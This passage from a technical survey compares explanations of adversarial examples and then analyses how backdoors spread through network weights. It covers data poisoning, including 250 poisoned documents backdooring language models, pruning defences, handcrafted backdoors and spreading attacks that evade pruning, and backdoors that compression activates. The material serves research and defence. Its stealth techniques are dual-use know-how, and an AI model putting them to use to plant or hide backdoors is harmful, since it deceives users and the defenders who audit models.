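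A feature read out of superposition resembles a neuron with a dense mixture, but superposition results from a shortage of room, while dense mixtures form even in a network that has room for pure features. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition may be the best solution for a network of a given size, even with unlimited data. If so, removing it would mean representing fewer features.

### Networks with more and less superposition

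The networks of Elhage and colleagues receive a list of feature strengths x, compress it to m numbers and try to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions and b is a bias. The experimenters controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent. When five features of unequal importance were usually present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

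They then attacked networks of this type by changing the inputs by up to a tenth of the average input norm. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely following the number of features per dimension. When the data was extremely sparse, the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, so an ordinary search had almost no gradient to follow and they had to calculate the best attacks from the weights. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there were good theories that didn't involve it.

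Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. With the older attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. They relied mainly on a different attack, which adds a little noise to the input and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks stored their features as antipodal pairs. They do not explain the dip, but they conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. If so, that number alone is not enough to predict vulnerability.

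Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so the first experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also varied robustness directly, by training networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs at the same sparsity levels. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair that they compared in detail, the robust network had about half as much interference on average. Elhage and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce superposition, though they needed attacks of 80% of the input norm to eliminate it. Gorton and Lewis's robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters too.

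Stevinson and colleagues designed a task that let them check whether an attack really produces an error. Each input contains pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. After an attack, they added up the evidence again and counted a success only if the network's answer had changed but the correct answer had not. The networks were linear and had to represent each input as m numbers before scoring the classes.

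The most efficient input change for moving such a network from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the readout directions for the two classes. Attacks found by repeated gradient steps had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because the weights determine the gradient in any linear network, with or without superposition.

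The experiments that varied the number of dimensions per class are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. At least in this task, the drop came from crowding the classes into too few dimensions rather than from the difficulty of telling more classes apart, since a network with ten classes and five dimensions still had an accuracy of 87.2%.

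### Why the same attack works on another network

Superposition also gives a reason why attacks transfer between models, and it predicts when they should fail to. A feature's reading depends only on the overlaps, which don't change when the whole pentagon is rotated, so an attack on one network works equally well on a rotated copy. But suppose a second network arranges the same five features in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The neighbours of feature 1 are now 3 and 4, and the nearly opposite features are 2 and 5. The four changes that raised feature 1's reading by 0.22 in the first network lower it by 0.22 in the second.

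To test whether the data determine the arrangement of features, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions. When features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. In the third condition, the classes formed a circle and adjacent classes often occurred together. This left practically one possible arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Each figure is an average over 45 pairs of networks.

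The classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on photographs also developed similar overlaps from different starting weights, with related classes such as cats and dogs closer together. But a network first trained on millions of other photographs classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its ten classes ended up evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The researchers suggest that the other networks shared an arrangement because the same classes were hard for all of them to distinguish.

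Here, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the data push separate networks towards the same weakness, but the weakness is a by-product of how networks store or learn features. In the main rival explanation, it is not a by-product.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain real patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. People ignore these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy tends to use them because they improve its accuracy. On this view, an adversarial change works by replacing real evidence for one class with real evidence for another.

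"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that is not robust in this sense is called non-robust.

They also analyse a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the input numbers vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose the first number averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The weights are then 1 and 400. An average cat scores 5, with 1 from the first number and 4 from the second.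 Lowering the second number by 0.02 reduces the score by 8, to −3, so the classifier labels the cat a dog.

Tanay and Griffin's example also had a large weight on a number that hardly varies, but that number was unrelated to the class, so the weight was a mistake. Here the weight of 400 is correct, because using the second number as well as the first raises the classifier's accuracy from 84% to almost 99%. If most adversarial examples are of this kind, impurities in the weights don't cause them, and the weights that make the network vulnerable also make it more accurate on ordinary inputs.

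### The relabelled photographs

To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for instance, turn every dog into a cat.
3. They changed the photograph very slightly, so that the classifier gave it the new class. To a person it still showed the original object.
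4. They stored the changed photograph with the new class as its label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels, then tested it on ordinary test photographs with their correct labels.

A dog in this training set has the label "cat", and its only connection to cats is a change that nobody can see. The new network still labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

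The 43.7% result is more impressive, although it is lower. When the new classes are random, the changes might add slight visible evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leak and found it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the visible content always predicts the wrong class. A network that learned to label dog-like images as cats would get the real dogs in the test wrong, so its correct answers must come from the invisible changes.

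Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer. Separate networks learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are in the data, so a change that reverses the patterns misleads every network that uses them. They trained five network designs on the set with the fixed rule. When the same designs were trained normally, attacks computed against the original classifier most often misled the designs that had learned most from that set.

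### Replies from both sides

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn a good classifier. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, rather than the result of useful patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that useful but fragile patterns exist and are enough to keep networks vulnerable. The result also supports their account of transfer, because the changes that failed to transfer were useless for learning.

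Goh raised a subtler problem with the definitions. A feature can count as useful and non-robust because it combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. A neuron that responds to a dense mixture of features roughly fits this description, as does a feature with interference from other features. Ilyas and colleagues answer that their experiment rules out such cases, because a network trained only on changes to the useless part would fail on ordinary photographs.

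The answer is less decisive against superposition, because an attack through interference can still include the useful feature. In the pentagon, the most efficient way to raise the reading of feature 1 is to change the five features in the proportions 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so feature 1 itself changes most. Suppose each feature stands for a class, and a new network learns to recognise class 1 by this pattern and the other classes by the corresponding patterns. An ordinary input that contains only feature 1 then scores 1 for class 1 and at most 0.31 for any other class. The new network classifies this input correctly, although it learned from faint and contaminated examples. Gorton and Lewis propose an explanation of this kind, in which adversarial changes encode overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test it on the relabelled photographs.

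Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns are useful outside the training method that produced them. They used ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers to make two sets of images, one with only non-robust features and one with only robust features. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching different versions of the same image, by filling in hidden parts of an image, and by removing noise. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

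Li, Wang and colleagues report accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with natural images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, training with labels reached 0.65 of that accuracy with non-robust features and 0.88 with robust ones. Training to match versions of an image reached 0.07 and 0.78, respectively, and training to remove noise reached 0.14 and 0.86. Attacks computed against a network trained one way transferred poorly to networks trained another way. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts and compare them to a backdoor pattern, which also predicts a label without meaning anything.

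This weakens the idea that the patterns are as real as ears or tails, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and methods that train without labels don't select patterns for that correlation. The image sets came from classifiers trained with labels, so they may also lack fragile patterns that the other methods would use. However, the robust features came from such classifiers too, and they remained useful under every method.

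Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that the weakness lies in the data. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this classifier's robustness was limited under a stronger set of attacks and almost disappeared with the other training methods. This second finding is harder to answer than the first, because it shows that cleaning the data was not enough to make the classifier robust.

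These patterns may also not be entirely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance.

### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Both predict that attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data, and that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Accuracy could fall either because the network gives up useful patterns or because it has room for fewer features once they can no longer overlap. The large loss of clean accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment on photographs is also consistent with both explanations.

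Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is ambiguous for the same reason. They could not measure superposition in the network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity more accurately when the network was more robust. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But a network that had stopped using fragile patterns would also have fewer features to rebuild, even if the remaining ones overlapped as much as before.

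They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. A strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if it worked by pushing many features at once. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so a large increase in active features cannot be a general mark of adversarial inputs.

If superposition causes the vulnerability, a network given more dimensions and the same data should become more robust, whereas if fragile patterns in the data cause it, the network should go on using them. The task with k classes supports the superposition explanation, because every part of the input counts towards the correct answer, which leaves no fragile patterns to exploit. The example with the weights 1 and 400 has a dimension for each of its two features, so it is vulnerable without any superposition. Each cause can therefore produce vulnerability without the other.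 Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be sufficient, while Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main cause in real networks but acknowledge that they cannot measure its share.

On photographs, widening the layer where features share space has so far done little to protect classifiers from attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, each with a bottleneck of m numbers just before it scored the ten classes. With m = 2, the overlaps between the class directions predicted much of what an attack did to the other classes' scores. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. But between those two widths, accuracy under attack rose only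 from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The attack therefore removed a larger share of the wider networks' correct answers.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that the vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity. The figures also show that crowding at the bottleneck did not keep the networks vulnerable, because they stayed vulnerable when it was relieved. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, could still be responsible, and so could fragile patterns in the photographs. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change. If several weaknesses require changes of similar size, removing the one the attack was using will hardly improve accuracy under attack, because the attack can use another.

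## How widely a backdoor is spread through a model

Unlike a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, a backdoor results from changes that somebody caused, so a defender might hope to find and reverse those changes. Whether this is possible depends on three questions that people often conflate: which weights the attack changed, which weights the planted behaviour needs, and which weights would be enough to create it in another model.

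### Changed, necessary and sufficient weights

Suppose a model has a neuron that outputs 1 when the input contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. A single weight, D, connects the phrase to this neuron, and nothing uses the neuron's output. An attacker fine-tunes the model, which changes three other weights. Weights A and B each connect the neuron to an error score, and both go from 0 to 5. Weight C goes from 0 to 1 but does not affect the score. The model errs if the score exceeds 4, and the score is now 10 when the input contains the phrase.

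The attacker changed weights A, B and C. To find out which weights are necessary, we can remove each one separately and check whether the error stops. The score is still 5 without A or without B, and removing C makes no difference. Removing D stops the error, because the neuron no longer responds to the phrase. So the only weight that is necessary on its own is D, which the attacker never changed.

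Weights are sufficient if copying them into the original model produces the error. Copying either A or B alone gives a score of 5 and creates the backdoor. But copying A, B and C into a model without the phrase neuron does not create a backdoor. Which weights are necessary or sufficient also depends on the score above which the model errs. If that threshold were 8, A and B would both be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

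Adding the whole weight difference to the original model recreates the backdoored model, and subtracting it from the backdoored model removes everything that fine-tuning added. Both results are trivial, so the useful question is how small a part of the difference would have the same effect.

Most experiments test necessity, because a researcher can remove parts of a model without having the original. Some attacks on reused models also provide evidence about sufficiency. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on pre-trained encoders, which turn images into lists of features. Many developers use these encoders as the first part of their own classifiers, which inherit the backdoor if the encoder is compromised. The encoder's weights are therefore sufficient for the backdoor once a developer has trained a final part on top, but this does little to locate the backdoor because the encoder is usually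 most of the model.

### How poisoned training writes a backdoor

When an attacker poisons the training data, ordinary gradient descent installs the backdoor, and no single step has to change any weight much. Suppose 1,000 inputs to a neuron are 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Their weights start at zero, and the poisoned examples have a target score of 10. Since the inputs are all equal, each step moves all the weights by the same amount. If each poisoned example closes 2% of the remaining gap between the score and its target, the first one moves every weight by only 0.0002. The score passes 4 after 26 examples and reaches 9.9 after 250, when each weight is close to 0.01.

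Clean examples do not undo this, however many there are. The 1,000 inputs are zero without the trigger, so clean examples produce no gradient for their weights. In this simple model, the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found much the same in language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They consider a rise of 50 a sign of clearly garbled output, and by the end of training the rise was above 200 at every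 model size.

The researchers also continued training a model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch (the examples used for one gradient step) contained many of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, but leave this for further study.

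Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Producing garbled text is easy to learn, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The models were also much smaller than the largest current ones. The number of documents does not show how many weights the backdoor occupies.

Many small steps can also produce a concentrated backdoor. In a network with several layers, a neuron contributes a·b·x to the score, where x is how strongly the trigger excites it, b is its incoming weight and a is its outgoing weight. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so each weight speeds up the other's growth. Suppose two neurons start with weights of 0.1, but the trigger excites the first twice as strongly as the second. If each step increases the first neuron's weights by 2% and the second's by 1%, the first neuron contributes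 twice as much as the second at the start and 14 times as much after 100 steps. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a small lead at the start determines which neuron learns a feature.

### Neurons that stand out

Pruning defences rely on the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons. Fine-Pruning (2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (2021) searches for changes to neurons' weights that activate the backdoor, then removes the neurons identified this way.

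Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks on image classifiers against 17 defences, including these two. They also measured how strongly a trigger affects each neuron k:

average over clean images x of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖

where fₖ is the neuron's output and T adds the trigger. They plotted this value for 512 neurons in a late layer. The backdoored networks had much higher values than clean ones, and some neurons stood out from the rest. For ten of the attacks, they then set the weights of every neuron above a threshold to zero. In each case, they could choose the threshold so that the backdoor stopped working while clean accuracy stayed high.

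This is good evidence that these backdoors depended on a limited group of neurons and that the network did not need those neurons for ordinary images. A defender could not run this test, though, because it requires the trigger. Real defences have to find the neurons by other means, and their results are less consistent. The table gives attack success rates in percent for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For the poisoning attacks, 5% of the training images carried the trigger.

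| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 |
| Picture blended into the image (Blend) | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Blended trigger made to resemble clean images in the network's activity (Adap-blend) | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 |
| Direct edit of one neuron in almost every layer (DFBA) | 100 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

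Fine-Pruning hardly affected two of the blended triggers, so the neurons idle on clean images are not always the ones a backdoor needs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did better, but Adap-blend still worked on two thirds of the triggered images. Xu and colleagues count an attack as defeated when its success rate falls below 60%. By this lenient standard, at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence defeated each of the 12 attacks.

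They also conclude that defences based on fine-tuning generally work better than pruning, and suggest this is because fine-tuning can adjust every neuron. Their averages support this conclusion only weakly, since fine-tuning left a lower attack success rate than pruning for seven attacks and a higher one for five. The largest exception is DFBA, the most localised attack in the table, which succeeded on average 5.0% of the time after pruning and 54.6% after fine-tuning. If a backdoor depends on one neuron per layer, removing that neuron is more reliable than retraining the whole network.

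A small number of neurons can contain many weights. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a typical neuron has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 incoming weights, and pruning the neuron disables all of them. A backdoor that depends on ten such neurons could result from the sum of 46,080 small weights. The pruning results therefore show that backdoors are localised in particular neurons, but they do not contradict the claim that many small weights jointly cause them.

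A neuron near the output may also be necessary only because signals from many earlier neurons meet there, so how concentrated a backdoor appears can depend on where in the network researchers look. Khilar found that a backdoor needed the first eight layers together, but no single block of four, which suggests some redundancy between layers. This does not show whether the backdoor used few or many neurons within those layers.

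### The smallest change that works

An attacker who edits weights directly can aim from the start to spread the backdoor across many weights, as Garg did by limiting how far any weight could move. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) calculates how far a network's weights must move before its output changes, using the norm of the weight difference to measure the total change.

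For a single layer there is an exact answer under certain conditions. If a neuron receives the list of inputs z and its sum has to change by s, the smallest change to its weights is

Δw = s · z / ‖z‖²

The smallest weight change that raises a weighted sum by a given amount moves each weight in proportion to its input. If 1,000 inputs all equal 1, the smallest change that raises the sum by 10 adds 0.01 to every weight and has a norm of about 0.32. Adding 10 to a single weight raises the sum by the same amount, but that change has a norm of 10, more than 30 times as large. An attack that keeps the norm small will therefore spread the change across many weights. Gradient descent reached almost the same solution in the case with 250 poisoned examples because it also moved each weight in proportion to its input.

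This preference for many small edits depends on how one measures the change. The norm is smaller when the edits are spread out, because squaring makes one large change count for much more than many small ones with the same total size. If one adds up the absolute sizes of the edits instead, the two solutions tie at 10.

The formula also shows that a change to every weight can have a simple structure. The smallest change that gives a layer the required output for one input is a matrix of rank one, which means that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, 2,000 numbers would describe the change to all one million weights. If the outputs for several of the model's inputs have to change, the rank is at most the number of those inputs, and the change is close to a matrix of lower rank if the layer receives similar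 activity for all of them. Triggered inputs share the trigger, so a backdoor could change every weight slightly and still be close to a matrix of low rank.

The main bound in the paper covers changes to any number of layers:

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest score, and ‖Δθ‖ is the norm of the weight difference. L is a constant such that this difference moves the vector of class scores by a distance of at most L‖Δθ‖. An attack reduces the margin most efficiently by lowering the correct score and raising a rival score by the same amount. Each score then moves by at most L‖Δθ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 · L‖Δθ‖. If the margin is larger than this, the label cannot change.

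For one image and one ResNet-18, Evans and Tanner measured a margin of 2.55 and estimated L at about 564. Any weight change that alters this label must then have a norm of at least 0.0032. A change of that norm, spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights, alters each weight by about a millionth. The bound rules out smaller changes but does not guarantee that a change of this size would work. It also applies to only one input at a time, while a backdoor must change the output on many triggered inputs without disturbing the clean ones.

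They tested the bound by pruning the network. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights made a change with a norm of 0.0020, below the minimum needed to change the label, and the label stayed the same. The label changed only after they had removed 17%, when the norm was 0.091, almost 29 times the minimum. Pruning evidently moved the weights in a far less harmful direction than the worst one. The minimum is also less certain than it looks in the formula, because they estimated L from the network's slopes at its current weights, and those slopes can change as the weights move.

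Letting an attack change more layers can never increase the smallest total change it needs, because it can leave the extra layers alone. Evans and Tanner found that the total change in a ten-layer linear network decreased as they let retraining adjust more layers. Spreading a backdoor across layers can therefore make it smaller overall. Poisoned training may not find such a solution, because it minimises the loss rather than the distance the weights move.

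### Backdoors that only seem to be gone

A defence may stop a planted behaviour without removing its cause. In the example with a thousand weights of 0.01, deleting 610 of them lowers the error score from 10 to 3.9, just below the threshold of 4, so the attack success rate would be zero. But if later training raised each of the 390 remaining weights by 0.0003, the score would rise above 4 again.

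Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers with a backdoor that stays hidden until a small change activates it. The change is compression, a routine step that reduces the computation needed to run a model. In one classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate before compression was 10.1%, about the same as guessing. Reducing the rank of the final layer's weight matrix from 10 to 8 raised the success rate to 96.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

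This kind of compression removes the directions in which the matrix has the least effect overall. In the uncompressed model, the two removed directions suppressed the backdoor on triggered images. The label changes when the removed part contributed more than the whole of the correct class's margin, because what remains then favours the wrong class. Researchers usually use ablation to find parts whose removal stops a behaviour, but here the removal activated the backdoor.

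The effect was less clear-cut in Phi-2, a language model. The attack already succeeded 32.0% of the time before pruning. Pruning 20% of the weights raised that rate to 99.3%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean inputs from 90.0% to 64.5%.

Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that prepare a model to seem harmless until a single bit of a stored weight flips while the model is in use. The flip creates a backdoor in the prepared model, but would probably do nothing in another model. Counting only the flipped bit would make the backdoor look extremely localised, because it would leave out the preparation in the other weights.

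These models were all designed to hide a backdoor, so they do not show how often an ordinary one returns after a defence. But ordinary backdoors can survive much clean training. In the language-switching experiment of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the success rate fell only slowly during at least 1,700 further steps without poisoned data. Three ways of distributing the poisoned examples all produced success rates of almost 100%, but the backdoors then weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Two backdoors with the same success rate can therefore take different amounts of training to remove.

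### Few neurons, ordinary-looking weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can occupy few neurons without being easy to find from unusual weights. They edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly instead of training them on poisoned data. The backdoors used between 3% and 10% of the neurons in the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The attack success rate was at least 96% for every network, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

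They then compared the distribution of weights in each layer of the edited network with the distributions in a clean network and a poisoned one. All three closely followed the same bell curve, even for the network with the largest share of edited weights. This was partly because they had kept the edited weights within each layer's original range.

A distribution also doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Suppose a trigger sets the inputs to 500 weights to 1, and the weights come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With random signs, their sum is typically about 1.1 in size. If the same weights were all positive, the sum would be about 20, because their signs would match the inputs, as they do in an adversarial direction. In a layer with a million weights, this difference would hardly change the overall distribution, because the layer has many positive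 and negative weights of every size. The shape of the distribution alone therefore does not reveal the edits, though someone who had the exact original model could subtract it and see every one.

Hong and colleagues also think that random noise removes backdoors made of small changes to many weights, such as Garg's, and that limiting the size of the largest weights removes backdoors made of a few large changes. Their own backdoors survived both methods. The success rate was still at least 98% when the noise was strong enough to reduce clean accuracy by 5%, and at least 86% with limits on weight size.

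The small size of the changes does not by itself mean that noise will remove a backdoor. If an attack adds 0.01 to each of a thousand weights, it raises the score by 10. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.3, because most of it cancels out. Noise could remove such a backdoor if the attack raised the score only just above the threshold, which is likely when an attacker makes the edits as small as possible. A backdoor that raises the score further above the threshold should withstand more noise, however many weights it uses.

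Fine-Pruning should have little effect on the handcrafted backdoors, because Hong and colleagues avoided neurons that are idle on clean inputs. On photographs of house numbers, handcrafted backdoors kept success rates of 89% to 96% after Fine-Pruning, compared with 69% to 80% for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the poisoned backdoors did better, with 93% to 98% compared with 81% to 90% for handcrafted ones, so these poisoned backdoors evidently did not depend on idle neurons either.

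Five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the handcrafted backdoors by at most about 11 percentage points, and of the poisoned ones by up to 16. The handcrafted backdoors were therefore not easy to remove, even though they were confined to a few neurons.

### The same trigger with a different installation

Most comparisons between attacks change both the trigger and the training method, which makes their effects hard to separate. Xu and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and changed only the training, using an attack called Grond in which the attacker controls the training. After each round, Grond weakens the neurons that stand out, so later rounds have to build the backdoor from other neurons.

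This spread the backdoor much more widely through the model. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor's average success rate was 91.7% after the four pruning defences and 93.4% after the five fine-tuning defences. When Xu and colleagues used the trigger to find and remove the most affected neurons, accuracy on clean images fell as well, because the backdoor and the ordinary classification shared neurons.

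Without the weakening step, the backdoor was easier to remove. In one network, after a defence that fine-tunes the model and corrects unusually large weights, the backdoor's success rate was 2.4% without the step and 92.0% with it. The trigger and network design were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how training installed the backdoor.

Adding the step to other attacks also helped them survive Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The gain was large when the trigger was a patch or a blended picture, but small when it was a slight warping of the image. Xu and colleagues suspect that a very faint trigger works only if a few neurons respond strongly to it. If so, the choice of trigger limits how far an attacker can spread a backdoor.

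Grond's trigger may make the backdoor easier to spread through the model. It is a universal adversarial perturbation, computed on a clean network to push any image towards the target class. With random noise of the same maximum strength as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time, even without a defence. The adversarial trigger probably uses sensitivities the network would have had anyway, like the unchanged weight D in the example with the phrase neuron. If so, training has less to add, and the weight difference contains only part of what makes the backdoor work.

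Grond is also evidence that widely spread backdoors can survive noise. Xu and colleagues added noise to the weights that rescale each neuron's output. The highest noise level reduced clean accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, but the attack success rate stayed above 96% at every level.

How far a backdoor spreads through a model depends heavily on how the attacker installed it. In image classifiers, ordinary data poisoning tends to produce prominent neurons, because nothing in the training prevents the backdoor from relying mostly on the strongest ones. An attacker who controls the training can prevent this, and one who edits the weights directly can either change a few neurons or make many small changes. A company that trained its own classifier on data from the web has better reason to search for prominent neurons than a customer who received a finished model from a stranger. For language models,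 there is too little evidence to say which pattern is more common.

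## Why weights of little average influence can control rare behaviour

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a network usually works without them and a backdoor might depend on them. Engineers also remove unneeded parts to make a network smaller or faster. Both tasks require a way to score how much a weight matters, and the common scoring methods can give completely different results for the same weight.

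### Four kinds of unimportance

The simplest score of a weight's importance is its magnitude, |w|. Computing it requires no data, but it doesn't account for the input the weight multiplies. A weight of 5 contributes nothing if its input is always zero, while a weight of 0.001 contributes 10 if its input is 10,000.

Scores based on the gradient take the data into account. The gradient is how fast the loss changes when a weight moves, but its plain average over the training data is a poor guide to importance. By the end of training, the examples that would push a weight up roughly balance those that would push it down, so the average is near zero even for vital weights. Researchers therefore square the gradient before averaging it. The standard version is the Fisher information:

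F = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y for input x. The average is over a sample of inputs and, for each input, over the possible outputs weighted by their probabilities. F is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions.

Firing frequency describes a neuron and, indirectly, all the weights attached to it. For a ReLU neuron with output h(x), it is

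firing frequency = share of sample inputs x with h(x) > 0

Other kinds of neuron seldom output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as not firing. A neuron that rarely fires is called dormant. When it does not fire, small changes to its weights have no effect on the network's output, as with h₂ in the two-pixel network.

Curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the weights change by a list of amounts δ, the loss changes by about

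ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. After training g is close to zero, so the second term usually decides the outcome. Removing a single weight w changes it by −w and therefore costs about ½Hw², where H is now the curvature for that weight alone. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 costs 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 costs 0.005. Pruning by magnitude would remove the weight of 0.1, although its removal does a hundred times as much damage.

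A neuron that rarely fires can still have weights with high Fisher information. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand and one of its weights has a gradient of 10 on those inputs, the average squared gradient is 0.1. A weight with a gradient of 0.1 on every input has an average of 0.01. Conversely, a neuron can fire on every input and have no influence if nothing later in the network uses its output.

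Fisher information and curvature tend to agree in a well-trained model, but both describe the effect of small changes, and removing a weight can be a large change. Suppose a classifier choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 99.99%, which corresponds to a score of 9.2, and a single weight contributes 20 to that score. The loss is almost flat there, with a slope and a curvature of about 0.0001. The formula for ΔL predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by about 0.02. Removing it actually lowers the score to −10.8, so the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of almost 100% and the loss rises by about 10.8.

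### The argument from averages

Apart from magnitude, these scores are all averages over a sample, so they measure average influence. The same average taken only over triggered inputs measures conditional influence. If a share q of the sample contains the trigger, then

average influence = (1 − q) · influence on ordinary inputs + q · influence on triggered inputs

The argument that a low-ranked weight can control a backdoor has three premises:

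- The score is an average over a sample.
- The trigger is rare in the sample or absent from it, so q is close to zero.
- The weight matters only on triggered inputs, so its influence on ordinary inputs is zero.

It follows that the weight's score is close to zero, however strongly it affects triggered inputs.

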